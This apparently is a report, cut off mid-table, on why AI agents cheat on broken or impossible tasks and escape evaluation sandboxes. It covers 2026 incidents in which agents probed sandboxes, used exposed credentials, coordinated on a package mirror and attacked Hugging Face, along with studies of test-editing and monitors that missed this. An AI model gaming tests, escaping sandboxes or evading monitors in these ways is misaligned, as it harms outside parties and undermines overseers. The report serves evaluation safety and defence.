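ExploitGym was the test behind the July intrusion into Hugging Face, and its creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI checked its own results and found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved despite many attempts. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

The gap is even larger per task. The 198 unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, or about 0.47% each, while the 700 solved tasks accounted for 7%, or 0.01% each. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI rounded the 93%, so the true ratio could be between about 44 and 51.

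This ratio counts tasks rather than agents or messages, so it doesn't mean that agents with unsolved tasks were 47 times as likely to misbehave. An agent that solves its task quickly also has less time to find a message board. And OpenAI counts tasks as "unsolved" whether they are impossible or just too hard for current models. Still, OpenAI concluded that these tasks were a significant factor in leading models to probe their sandbox. It also blamed the models' persistence and messages from other agents.

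OpenAI also gave its agents a range of reasoning allowances, some far larger than its customers get, and found that the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe the sandbox and join the board. This effect is hard to separate from that of difficulty, because an agent stuck on an impossible task will tend to use whatever allowance it has.

### Tasks made impossible on purpose

Deliberately breaking tasks can remove some of this confusion. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took coding tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the instructions. One version changes a single expected value, so a function that should return 4 has to return 5. The other keeps the original test and adds one that requires a different result for the same input. No honest solution can pass, so every pass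 counts as cheating. The researchers instructed the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the tasks with contradictory tests and o3 on 49%, while GPT-4.1 seldom did. But on LiveCodeBench's smaller, single-file problems, GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong value. The rate of cheating on impossible tasks evidently varies, even for the same model.

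The wording of the prompt made a large difference on the small problems. GPT-5 cheated on 1% of the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks with the strict prompt and 92% with a looser one. Even with the strict prompt, o3 still cheated on 33%. The wording mattered less on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated on 54% with the strict prompt and 66% with a looser one.

Zhong and colleagues also restricted the models' access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and reduced cheating most in models like Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Read-only access couldn't stop a model from writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the output needed to pass it.

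### How 2026 models respond

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment on newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The prompt asked for code that followed the specification, but it also stated that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts:

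| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts where the model clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | None to explain |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | None to explain |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 |

In 97% of the cheating attempts, the models recognised the conflict in their reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash never edited the test file, so protecting it would have made no difference to them.

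"Cheating" is a slightly harsh word for some of this, since the prompt made passing the tests the condition for acceptance. Ozer and Nti tested that objection by adding a sentence that gave the specification priority over the tests and made reporting a conflict an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts, and in 279 the agent left the bad test failing and reported it. On these small tasks, then, all the models could act as intended when told how to handle a conflict between the specification and the tests.

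Agents seem more likely to cheat when they see signs that honest work is failing. In an exploratory analysis, Ozer and Nti found that a prompt describing repeated failure and criticism raised cheating from 68% to 86% among DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-5.6, whereas threatening to shut the model down had no effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found a similar effect with ImpossibleBench problems. When agents could see that six teammates had submitted honest code and failed, 14% cheated, while none did in teams of the same size that saw no earlier attempts.

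### Tasks that broke by accident

No one meant to make the tasks in the 2026 incidents impossible, so a review has to check for this problem. OpenAI's first message board began with training tasks whose files the agents couldn't open. One of those agents had controlled web access, but it couldn't find its file through ordinary searches and then tried a Hugging Face user's exposed credential. OpenAI found that this kind of probing was especially common when tools or internet access were missing or broken. The agent that took over its browser to change a post's time stamp was in the same position.

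Anthropic found a milder version in its own training. Some tasks that involved operating simulated websites had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. Models responded by inventing data, guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other users' accounts, sometimes arguing that this was acceptable in a simulation. Such episodes made up only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training, but they were concentrated in these tasks. In two of Anthropic's four real incidents, the model had also lost contact with its target before it attacked anyone else. AISI's faulty prompts had a similar effect by making a solvable challenge look impossible.

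### Shortcuts on tasks that can be solved

AISI doesn't think the faulty prompts fully explain what happened, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Models also cheat on tasks that people can finish. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR tested GPT-5.6 on more than 100 coding tasks that take humans between a few minutes and a day.

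The results of *BAITBENCH* (2026) fit the claim least well. It plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified 57.1% of final submissions as reward hacking. The rate was only 16.3% on a task whose data contained no signal, so that an honest agent could not get a good result. It was 82.5% on another task, where information about the same entities overlapped. Perhaps the shortcut was easier to find there. In any case, a tempting shortcut can matter more than a blocked honest route.

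Studies also differ on how a task's difficulty affects cheating. Gui found that tasks at the edge of the models' ability tended to draw cheating attempts from more models, as did Thaman's harder tasks. But in ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand a complicated program before it can cheat on it. That would reconcile the results, because no task in ImpossibleBench could be solved honestly, so the difficulty of the original task mostly affected how hard it was to cheat.

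A model given an impossible task won't necessarily misbehave. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack around a task with no honest solution, and none of its eight production models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that models which cheat more in agent tasks also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that doesn't exist. This suggests that the misbehavior partly reflects a tendency the model already has. A reviewer can't do much about that tendency, but can catch many of the impossible tasks that bring it out.

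### Running a reference solution

The most direct check is to run a known solution in the final environment, with the agent's permissions, network restrictions and time limits, and submit it to the real grader. A solution that works elsewhere may fail there. The spreadsheet task presumably made sense to someone who could open the linked files, but it was impossible in a sandbox without internet access.

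A single run before the test won't catch every problem. Anthropic's research model ran for longer than its target machine did, so the reviewer also has to compare the lifetime of every component with the longest run allowed. The early Opus 4.6 broke its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. Only a check during the run could have caught that, such as one that pauses the agent when its target stops responding.

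The reviewer should also submit an empty solution, which ought to fail, and look at why each submission passes or fails. Zhong and colleagues ran both the original fix and an empty one against their altered SWE-bench tests, and removed any task that either could pass. But a test file that doesn't run will also fail both submissions, so an evaluator who only counts failures can't tell a broken task from one that is impossible by design. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which used ImpossibleBench to study training, excluded 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests because the benchmark's changes had broken the test files.

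OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks, but that unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every problem is solvable. That is a fair point, since a solution that worked last week can fail today. Listing the tasks that no model has ever solved is much easier, because the results already exist, and people could start by inspecting those tasks.

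### A permitted way to stop

Some tasks will still break, so the agent needs an acceptable way to report the fault and stop. Zhong and colleagues gave models a phrase they could use to end the attempt and flag the task for a human. On the contradictory SWE-bench tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss of performance on the original tasks. It had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

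Vaid's results show how easily other instructions can undermine an exit. All agents could write "ABORT" and explain why, and GPT-5.6 Luna cheated only 7% of the time when it worked alone. But when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a teammate's successful cheat. The sentence that worked for every model in Ozer and Nti's experiment differed by also specifying which instruction took priority. An exit probably works best if the prompt makes clear that an honest report counts as a success, and the scoring must also count it as one.

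The command for aborting a task also has to work. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task before it attacked anyone else, but the command failed because Anthropic's evaluation harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. A working command would very likely have prevented the incident, and testing it once beforehand would have revealed the fault.

A penalty-free way to report a broken environment seems to work best before the agent has committed to another plan. Anthropic reran its research model with this option added. When the rerun started at the point where the model found its target gone, the model quit within four turns every time. When the rerun started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

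The main objection is that a model may use the exit to avoid hard work. Anthropic sees some of this in training. In 18.6% of the episodes it flagged for biased reasoning in Mythos 5, the model made up an excuse to give up. Evaluators can check for this by offering the same exit on tasks they know are solvable and counting how often models take it. Developers can also train models to tell impossible tasks from hard ones, as Anthropic does with its exercises on impossible tasks. Anthropic once worried that these exercises made models lazy, but now doubts that they were particularly to blame.

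### Limits on effort

A limit on time, reasoning or attempts stops an agent that would otherwise keep trying, but it can also cut off honest solutions that take a long time. Across the models in ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the contradictory versions from 33% to 38%. Whether the extra successes justify the extra cheating depends on what else the agent could reach while it keeps trying.

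A single limit doesn't suit every task. It makes more sense to allow long runs on tasks with a tested solution, and to pause for a human when the agent keeps failing or loses its target. Tasks without a known solution are harder to handle, because an evaluator who removed all 198 from ExploitGym might miss the first model able to solve one. Those tasks could run separately, with a working exit, a lower limit and no shared services.

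## Why red-teaming tends to miss these routes

Running a reference solution or trying to reach an outside website takes no special skill, and the organisations in these cases employ people who know how to break into computer systems. In three of the four best-documented cases, somebody knew about the route, or had seen a warning of it, and decided that it didn't yet call for action. In the fourth, Anthropic's, the open connection seems to have gone unnoticed until afterwards. The published cases therefore don't show that red-teaming is generally bad at finding simple routes.

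### A forecast about what models would do

In July 2025 an engineer at Epoch AI was trying to shrink the container images for SWE-bench, a coding benchmark later found to expose the fixes for its own tasks. In one typical image, the project's history took up 291 of the 330 megabytes specific to that task, which raised the question of whether to include it. The engineer thought a model should see past changes, as a human developer would, but not later ones, and explained how later changes might survive the benchmark's clean-up. The engineer wrote that a "sophisticated cheating model" could in theory find them, but that this was "unlikely to be a problem currently".

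It already was one. The leak that Jacob Kahn later reported involved Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released in May, two months before the forecast.

The engineer found the route while saving disk space, without any red-teaming, and was wrong only about the models. The word "sophisticated" may explain the mistake. Someone who pictures a skilled attacker will ask when models will become skilled enough, but a model needed only a routine command to read the later history. Epoch AI left the history in its published images because they had to match the originals, a sensible aim for a project about file sizes.

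This is weak evidence about how red teams think, since it comes from one engineer's side note. The forecast was also hedged, and it may have been roughly right about how common the problem was. The benchmark's designers believed the leak had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, although they had only searched quickly.

The psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, called weaknesses of this kind latent conditions. Designers and managers create them, and they can lie dormant for years until a local event triggers them. SWE-bench's images had always contained the fixes, and the trigger was the arrival of models that looked for them. Reason wanted organisations to search for latent conditions before an accident instead of concentrating on whoever made the last mistake. His idea is less useful for deciding which to repair first, because any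 large system has many latent conditions and most never cause an accident.

### Risks that somebody had accepted

AISI knew about the internet connection in its July 2026 tests. It had assessed the risk for earlier models, accepted it, and was slow to reassess it. A red team that reported the connection would have learned that it was intentional.

AISI already had much of the information it needed to reconsider. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published three days before the first unsanctioned action in AISI's tests, draws on several of AISI's findings. AISI had found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated corporate network, a task it estimated would take human experts several working days. It had also described a model that was accidentally given an impossible challenge, tried to get directly into the evaluation infrastructure,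 and set off a security alert. AISI also knew how to restrict access, since it says it already uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the booster rockets' seals. Each safe return gave them more reason to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, and they gradually accepted more of it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and stressed that the people involved were mostly following the rules. AISI's case looks similar in that open internet access had become standard in its cyber tests and common practice elsewhere. But NASA's engineers kept seeing damage and explaining it, whereas AISI's main problem was that it hadn't updated its judgement as the models changed.

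AISI can fairly argue that a test of ability shows what a model can do but provides little evidence of what it will choose to do. Epoch AI draws the same distinction in arguing that OpenAI's incident was unsurprising as a demonstration of hacking ability. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told to leave outsiders alone. That view was reasonable after many uneventful tests, but AISI should have become less confident in it after the model targeted the evaluation infrastructure.

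### Alarms during a hacking test

OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what its agents were doing. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | No response reported |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a scan for services that accept connections | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
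| July 5 | An alert after the package mirror failed led to signs of an administrator-level break-in | Rebuilt the mirror and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A tool flagged unusual account activity | Stopped ExploitGym and linked it to the break-in the next day |

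The June alert is the most revealing. The responders worked out, largely correctly, that agents were using the mirror as an improvised message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. Two weeks after the alert, agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would help, but in June people had much more time than that. They had read an accurate alert but lacked a reason to treat it as an emergency. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice to continue. One possible explanation is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an agent scanning a network can look like it is doing its job. In July, the responders treated the break-in as a security incident and repaired the flaw behind it before the tests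 resumed. About a day later, agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

Vaughan's idea fits this case better than AISI's, because OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than once and each time found a way to carry on. The process took about six weeks, compared with years at NASA. Gradual drift may not be necessary in a hacking test, since behaviour that would be alarming elsewhere is part of the assignment from the first day.

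The main objection is that this judgment relies on hindsight, since most alarms of this kind probably do come to nothing. *Avalon-M1* reports that agents probed the training platform in 25 environments, including a capture-the-flag environment where this happened in 23 of 146 sessions. Some probes ended the agent's own session, and the paper found no case in which an agent obtained credentials. Evaluators who stopped every hacking test at the first scan would finish very few. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts it received that summer, so it is hard to tell how much the one on June 27 stood out.

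Automated monitors have the same difficulty. Anthropic ran several of its own on the transcripts of its incidents. One, intended partly to catch unusually reckless actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the prompts, tool calls and results. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor had treated this as true. A second monitor, from Anthropic's coding product, would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions. Anthropic thinks the run may have looked too much like an ordinary exercise, which the monitor had instructions to allow.

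Anthropic's filters against cyber misuse would have stopped all three incidents it tested, but the task description itself triggered them, so evaluators can't use them in hacking tests. A filter loose enough to allow the task description may also miss the attack.

Outsiders have not checked OpenAI's account of its alerts, and Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI's investigation process was outside the scope of their work. Still, OpenAI's admission that some early signals could have prompted a faster response is fairly credible, because it had little to gain from saying so.

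### Audits of the wrong situation

Anthropic tested its models' behaviour before release, but those tests gave no warning of anything this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. It is now also adding runs of thousands of turns and situations with several agents. Longer runs matter because each run in the incidents involved at least ten hours of active work, which a short test doesn't reproduce.

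These audits examined the model, so even a good one would not have examined the network. A different group was responsible for the network and had little reason to ask what a model would do if it got out. Each group can therefore report a pass while relying on the other to catch the problem.

A mistaken belief about the network also limited Anthropic's search for past incidents. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts from runs where Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed other runs that turned out to have had access, including the one from January.

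Anthropic could only describe the gap this precisely after the incidents. Auditors choose from an enormous number of possible situations, and it would be unfair to expect them to have picked this exact combination. But the impossible task, which was half of the combination, was an obvious thing to include in an audit, because OpenAI's o1-preview had gone outside a broken exercise to get the flag in 2024.

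*Avalon-M1* reports that its team first found many kinds of flaw in its training environments by watching the model's runs, after code review had missed them. This suggests that reviews in general miss flaws partly because a model makes far more attempts than a reviewer does, including some at routes the reviewer assumed somebody had closed.

Reviewers can also miss exploits by judging flaws one at a time. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), a systematic audit of agent benchmarks, points out that some design flaws cannot be exploited alone but become serious when combined. A reviewer who rates each as minor may approve them all. However, the same audit found that many benchmarks had several major flaws leading to simple exploits, so people who look for simple routes evidently can find them.

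### What the published cases leave out

Published incidents overrepresent the routes that red teams miss, because a tester who finds an open connection and has it closed the same afternoon rarely writes a report about it. Estimating how often red teams miss simple routes requires knowing how many they catch, and nobody publishes that number. Without it, four memorable failures could reflect a miss rate of 80% or of 1%.

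The record is also skewed in the other direction, because it leaves out routes that nobody noticed. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion and made it public before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. If Hugging Face had been less alert, the case might have taken longer to surface. In Anthropic's case, at least, a later search offers some reassurance. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. It found the same four incidents again and no others as severe.

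OpenAI's case is also a poor example of a simple route, because the whole chain needed at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, by Epoch AI's count. A reviewer who had closed every simple route might still have failed to keep the agents off the internet. The message board is a better example. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents could write to it with only the permissions needed to install packages, and the mirror's software was apparently not designed to stop its users from communicating. So a red team looking for vulnerabilities could have tested that feature thoroughly and reported nothing wrong.

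Figures on ordinary breaches give only modest support to the idea that simple routes dominate. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 22% of breaches began with abused credentials and 20% with an exploited vulnerability. *M-Trends 2025*, from the security company Mandiant, attributed 33% of intrusions with a known entry route to exploits and 16% to stolen credentials. The difference partly reflects whose breaches each company sees. Many of the exploited vulnerabilities were already public, not zero-days. Verizon's percentages also leave out breaches caused by errors, so they don't show how often misconfiguration was to blame. Human attackers clearly use both simple and skilled routes, but these figures don't show which of them a red team had tested beforehand.

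### Experiments with planted flaws

The direct way to measure a miss rate is to plant known flaws and count how many the testers find. No one appears to have published such a trial of human red teams and AI sandboxes. The closest evidence comes from two experiments on code review, in which developers read a proposed change to a program and commented on it.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a code change containing one of two simple flaws. Both flaws came from failing to check user input, and the same principle would have fixed either. One left a database query open to an attack that appears in most security textbooks. The other let users enter a negative amount to their own advantage, and is not associated with any famous attack. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code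 contained a vulnerability and let them look again.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) put two flaws into a single change and divided 150 people into groups, some with no special instructions and others told to focus on security. The table combines the two experiments. For the first two flaws, the last column shows how many of the same people had found the flaw by the end of the second review.

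| Planted flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found after a warning or security instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Query open to a textbook attack | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Negative amount accepted | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Message exposing sensitive data | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated method of protecting passwords | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The first two rows support the idea that people look for attacks they recognise. The flaw without a well-known pattern was no harder to repair, yet two thirds of participants missed it even after the warning. Some mistook an ordinary bug in the code for the vulnerability.

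The lower rows show that instructions make a large difference. In the 2022 experiment, some participants who missed a flaw had assumed that somebody else was dealing with it. One thought the setting could be changed in another part of the software, and another expected a separate security assessment. Braz and colleagues gave two further groups a security checklist as well as the instruction to focus on security. One group's checklist was tailored to the planted flaws, but neither group did significantly better than the people given only the instruction.

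These participants were volunteers, mostly software developers, who did an online task in return for a small donation to charity. Professional red-teamers already have security in mind, so the right-hand column is the fairer comparison, and they would probably do better than the results there. But they could also assume that someone else has closed a route, particularly when two companies share a test environment.

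*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in automatic checks. Its researchers planted defects in a system that verifies the answers of untrusted software. The checks stopped all 44 of the more technical defects (five false proofs and 39 faults at a translation step) but missed 14 of the 17 cruder ones. They accepted all seven tests that could never fail, all three defects that hid the verdict in trusted code, two of three edits to a specification that was supposed to be fixed, and two of four attempts to bypass verification. After repairs, they stopped all 17. The researchers chose the defects for their own system, so the proportions don't generalise, but a system that stops technical errors can evidently still miss crude ones.

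### A trial that could settle the question

A proper trial would use copies of a realistic sandbox and evaluation harness. Some copies would contain one simple flaw, such as an open outbound connection, a leftover answer or a grader that accepts an empty submission. Others would contain a flaw that takes skill to exploit, and some would have no planted flaw. The organisers would assign red-teamers to copies at random. They would give everyone the usual instruction to break out, and ask half to look for routes that need no exploit as well.

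A test of whether red-teaming is especially bad at finding simple routes must include difficult ones for comparison. If testers miss 40% of the simple routes and 60% of the difficult ones, red-teaming is imperfect but not especially bad at finding simple routes. The claim holds only if testers miss simple routes more often than expected, given how easy those routes are.

The copies without planted flaws would show how many false alarms the testers raise. That number can be high. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems in simulated laboratories, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find flaws in the simulation on four tasks. Of the 39 flaws it claimed, 13 were real but minor, 11 were acceptable limits of the simulation and 15 were false alarms. Because nobody had planted the flaws, the experiment couldn't show how many the model had missed.

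People who did not build the sandbox should choose the flaws, and everyone should agree in advance on what counts as finding one. *EnvOS* (2026), which tests whether an evaluator notices corrupted records, used a sealed challenge that each tool could attempt only once. An outside AI agent designed its 56 cases and specified the correct verdicts. The researchers disputed 19 of those verdicts, about a third. That much disagreement would make the results of a small trial unreliable.

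The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose half of the testers with the usual instructions find a particular flaw, compared with 80% of those with the extra instruction. Each group would need about 39 testers to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Recruiting that many professionals would be expensive. Using AI agents as the testers would be much cheaper, and the results would be useful in their own right because OpenAI plans to rely more on automated red-teaming, though they wouldn't necessarily apply to people.

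In the published cases, a recurring failure is that somebody knew of a route or a warning and decided to carry on. Counting discoveries would not measure this, so the testers should rate how urgent each finding is. A separate group of responders could then receive those findings mixed with routine alerts from a hacking test and decide whether to stop the run. If testers find the simple routes but responders let the runs continue, training better red teams won't solve much of the problem.

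## Searching for simple routes before a run

A developer can start looking for simple routes without knowing how often red teams miss them. To do so, a reviewer writes down every assumption the test depends on about its boundary, lists the channels that could make any of them false, and tries each channel from inside the sandbox. Each step is easy to do badly, but careless work usually leaves detectable signs.

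### Writing down the assumptions

Some assumptions are stated in the prompt, such as that the agent has no internet access. Designers also assume, without writing it down, that the target company is fictional, that separate runs can't affect each other, that the target will stay up until the run ends, and that the agent can't read the grader's tests. The reviewer should write each assumption as a sentence that could turn out to be false, and record who confirmed it, how and when. The name matters because a shared control can easily end up with no one responsible for it, as may have happened between Anthropic and Irregular.

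The list should also cover the rules of the task. CAISI found that its rules for Cybench were too loose because it hadn't told models that they couldn't look up flags or walkthroughs online. For CVE-Bench, it had forbidden models to look up any additional information about the vulnerability, which was too strict because CAISI considered downloading the target's source code reasonable. A model that obeyed that rule strictly could have scored worse than one that ignored it. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while it had been running the benchmark with access. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a setting.

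Anthropic now asks its outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, but the reviewer has to check the network either way.

A careless list usually contains vague claims, such as "the sandbox is secure", that no test could disprove. Evidence that consists only of other documents is also a bad sign, because a network diagram, for example, shows what somebody meant to build, which may differ from what they built.

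### Listing the channels

The published cases suggest eight channels to examine. For each one, the reviewer can make an attempt that ought to fail:

| Channel | What to list | Attempt that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Files and history | Every place that might hold the answer or later code | Finding the reference answer on the machine |
| Network | Every machine the agent might come to control | Reaching an outside address that the reviewers own |
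| Names | Invented companies, domains and packages | Finding that a name has a real owner or is free for anyone to claim |
| Package services | Everything the service can do, including storage | Saving a file on the service |
| Credentials | Every password and token within reach, including planted ones | Using one for anything except its stated purpose |
| Other runs | Storage, caches and accounts that runs share | Leaving a mark in one run and finding it in another |
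| Grader | Everything the grader reads | Passing with an empty submission |
| People | Services through which the agent could contact somebody | Sending a message to an account that the reviewers own |

AISI's sandboxing protocol sorts isolation more coarsely, by tools, host and network. The accompanying toolkit has a container-based option for getting started, another for more complex environments, and one built on virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. (A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, so it usually separates the agent from its host more strongly than a container does.)

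AISI's three headings are a good way to begin a list of channels, but some channels don't fit them well. An invented company name belongs to none of them, and a grader that accepts an empty answer will do so even in a perfectly isolated sandbox.

The most common fault in a finished list is a service described only by its purpose. For example, the entry "Package server: installs software" leaves out the server's storage, which OpenAI's agents used for their notes.

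### Borrowing from hazard analysis

People who write such lists tend to think of attacks they have heard of, as the participants in Braz and colleagues' code reviews did. Engineers in older industries use methods that make them consider more ordinary possibilities too.

One is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team goes through a plant section by section and combines each quantity, such as the flow in a pipe, with a fixed set of guide words. "No flow", "more flow" and "reverse flow" each have to receive an answer, however unlikely they sound. The same words work fairly well on a sandbox:

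| Guide word | Question for the reviewer | Case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| No | What if the control or the target is missing? | The o1-preview exercise |
| More | What if the agent has more rights than it needs? | The browser with administrator rights |
| As well as | What else can this service do? | OpenAI's package mirror |
| Part of | What if a repair reached only some copies? | The SWE-bench Verified images |
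| Reverse | What if the connection starts from the inside? | ROME's tunnel |
| Other than | What if a name refers to something real? | The Opus 4.7 incident |
| Early | What if something ends before the run does? | The research model's target |

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson's group at MIT, describes a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. The controllers can be people, companies or machines. For each command, the analyst asks what happens if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it when they shouldn't, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it stops too soon or lasts too long. Asking what happens if nobody gives the command "stop the run" leads to the June 2026 alert at OpenAI, when the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. A HAZOP of the network would probably not have covered the on-call staff.

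HAZOP is quicker to apply to a technical boundary, and STPA is better at finding gaps between teams. Both produce many questions with boring answers, and a tired team will start writing "not applicable" in every row. The guide-word table is also an easy test of the method, because anyone filling it in already knows the incidents. It shows that the questions can describe these faults, but a team working before the incidents might still have answered the questions wrongly.

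### Trying each route from inside

A negative test attempts something that should be impossible, to confirm that it fails. A review that relied on documents instead shows why such tests are worth running. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in July 2025 and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. One item requires the agent to be fully isolated from the correct answers. The paper passed SWE-bench Verified on this item, on the grounds that the agent couldn't reach the host's file system. But the correct answers were available as later fixes in the agent's own copy of the repository.

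They also passed MLE-bench and WebArena on the same item. In 2026, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* listed answers the agent could reach among the main flaws of both. The two audits may have examined different versions, and the later one used a broader definition that includes answers available from a public address. Still, the earlier auditors were careful and were looking for exactly this kind of fault, and at least in the SWE-bench case, a search from inside the sandbox would have revealed their mistake.

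The test has to run in the configuration the agent will use, with the same images, accounts, permissions and services. It should also cover every machine and credential the agent could obtain during the run.

Each negative test needs a control. If an attempt to reach the internet fails, the network may be closed, or the testing program may be broken. Running the same test from a machine that is supposed to be online distinguishes the two. If every attempt failed and no control succeeded, the results are weak evidence that the sandbox is closed.

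Reviewers should repeat the tests after every change, including fixes, and try new methods each time. The OpenClaw agent in AISI's experiment and the agents behind OpenAI's second message board each found other ways around a fix.

Some changes affect the boundary without appearing to. OpenAI warns that gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from someone altering a system without realising that it matters for security. Changes outside the organisation can matter too. The checklist's researchers found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in the OSWorld benchmark had broken because the websites they used had changed. So it makes sense to run the tests on a schedule as well, because tests run before the latest change to the environment don't cover the current sandbox.

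Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model under test probe the sandbox before an evaluation begins. The model studies the configuration, then tries to escape under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. It is told to stop and report if it succeeds. The model may find routes that nobody has listed, but its results vary from run to run. If it would find a particular route in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that it finds that route at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

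In AISI's July tests, agents went out of scope in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, evaluators would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If it happened in one run in a thousand, they would need about 3,000. A full evaluation can involve thousands of runs, so Anthropic advises its partners to probe at length. A scripted test, by contrast, will usually find an open network path on its first attempt. A model could also hold back during the probe, so the scripted tests are still needed even if the probe finds nothing.

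### Agents that do nothing

The easiest way to test a grader is to run it on an agent that does no work. An agent that submits nothing or answers at random should score close to zero. On a multiple-choice test, random answers should score at the level of chance, such as 25% with four options. A higher score means the grader rewards something other than the skill it is supposed to measure.

τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, shows how badly this can go wrong. Some of its tasks ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to refuse. The grader checks whether the database is unchanged. An agent that stops immediately changes nothing, so it passes. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, which resolved 35%. On the retail tasks, the do-nothing agent scored 6%. An agent that simply returned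 all the data it could scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail ones.

Leaving the database unchanged is part of the right response in those tasks, so the grader should keep accepting it but also check that the agent looked up the booking and explained the refusal. Until it does, evaluators can publish the score of an agent that does nothing next to the other scores. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA reported anything similar, a comparison with a search engine.

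The checklist has three parts. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill in question. Outcome validity means that a passing grade really indicates success. The last part covers what the developers report about their benchmark's weaknesses. Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. These are some of the errors that the researchers measured:

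| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
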